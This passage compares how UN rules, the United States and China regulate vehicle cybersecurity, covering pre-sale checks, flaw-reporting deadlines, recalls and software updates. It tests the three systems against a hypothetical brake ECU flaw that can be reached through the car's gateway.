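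For automated driving, China still relies on conditional permits while it prepares its national standard. In December 2025 MIIT approved the first two models for use on specified roads, one from Changan at up to 50 km/h and one from Arcfox at up to 80 km/h.

### Three systems side by side

| | UN rules | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who checks | An approval authority or its testing organisation | The manufacturer, then NHTSA if it has cause. BIS checks declarations about suppliers | MIIT, using designated laboratories |
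| When | Before sale, then through reports at least once a year | Mostly after sale | Before sale, then when the manufacturer registers updates |
| Against what | Broad goals and the manufacturer's own risk assessment | Safety standards without security requirements, and rules on suppliers' origin | A management system, a risk assessment and fixed tests |
| After someone finds a flaw | Repair within a "reasonable timeframe". The authority can withdraw approval, and national law governs recalls | Notice within five working days if it is a safety defect, then free repair. NHTSA can order a recall | Notice to MIIT within two days. The market regulator can order a recall |

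China's two-day deadline for reporting flaws comes from 2021 rules on vulnerabilities in network products. The deadline gives the government early warning, but critics abroad worry that Chinese intelligence services could exploit reported flaws before anyone repairs them.

Suppose a researcher finds that a brake ECU fitted to 300,000 cars restarts when it receives a malformed message. The pedal still works, but the car has no anti-lock or automatic emergency braking for four seconds. The gateway wrongly lets such messages through from the infotainment system.

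China's tests would have the best chance of catching the error in the gateway before sale, because laboratories must try to get forbidden requests through it. The tests might well miss the fault in the ECU. Under R155, the authority might find either problem if the manufacturer had rated the risk as high and the sample included it. The US would not have required anyone outside the company to look for either problem before sale.

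The American system is fairly strong after the flaw is discovered. Once the manufacturer decides that the flaw is a safety defect, it has five working days to report it, and the recall notice is public. The weakness is that the manufacturer could delay this decision by arguing that drivers can still brake. In China, it could not delay its report by disputing the danger, because the two-day deadline applies to vulnerabilities in general. R155 sets no such deadline, so the authority might first learn of the flaw from the annual report unless the manufacturer considered it urgent.

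The American software ban would not cover the ECU's software, whatever the supplier's nationality, because the software provides neither connectivity nor automated driving. The repair might reach American cars first, since NHTSA does not approve updates before release. In China, the manufacturer would have to register the update with the authorities. Under UN rules, it would have to ask the approval authority first if the change affected the car's brake approval.
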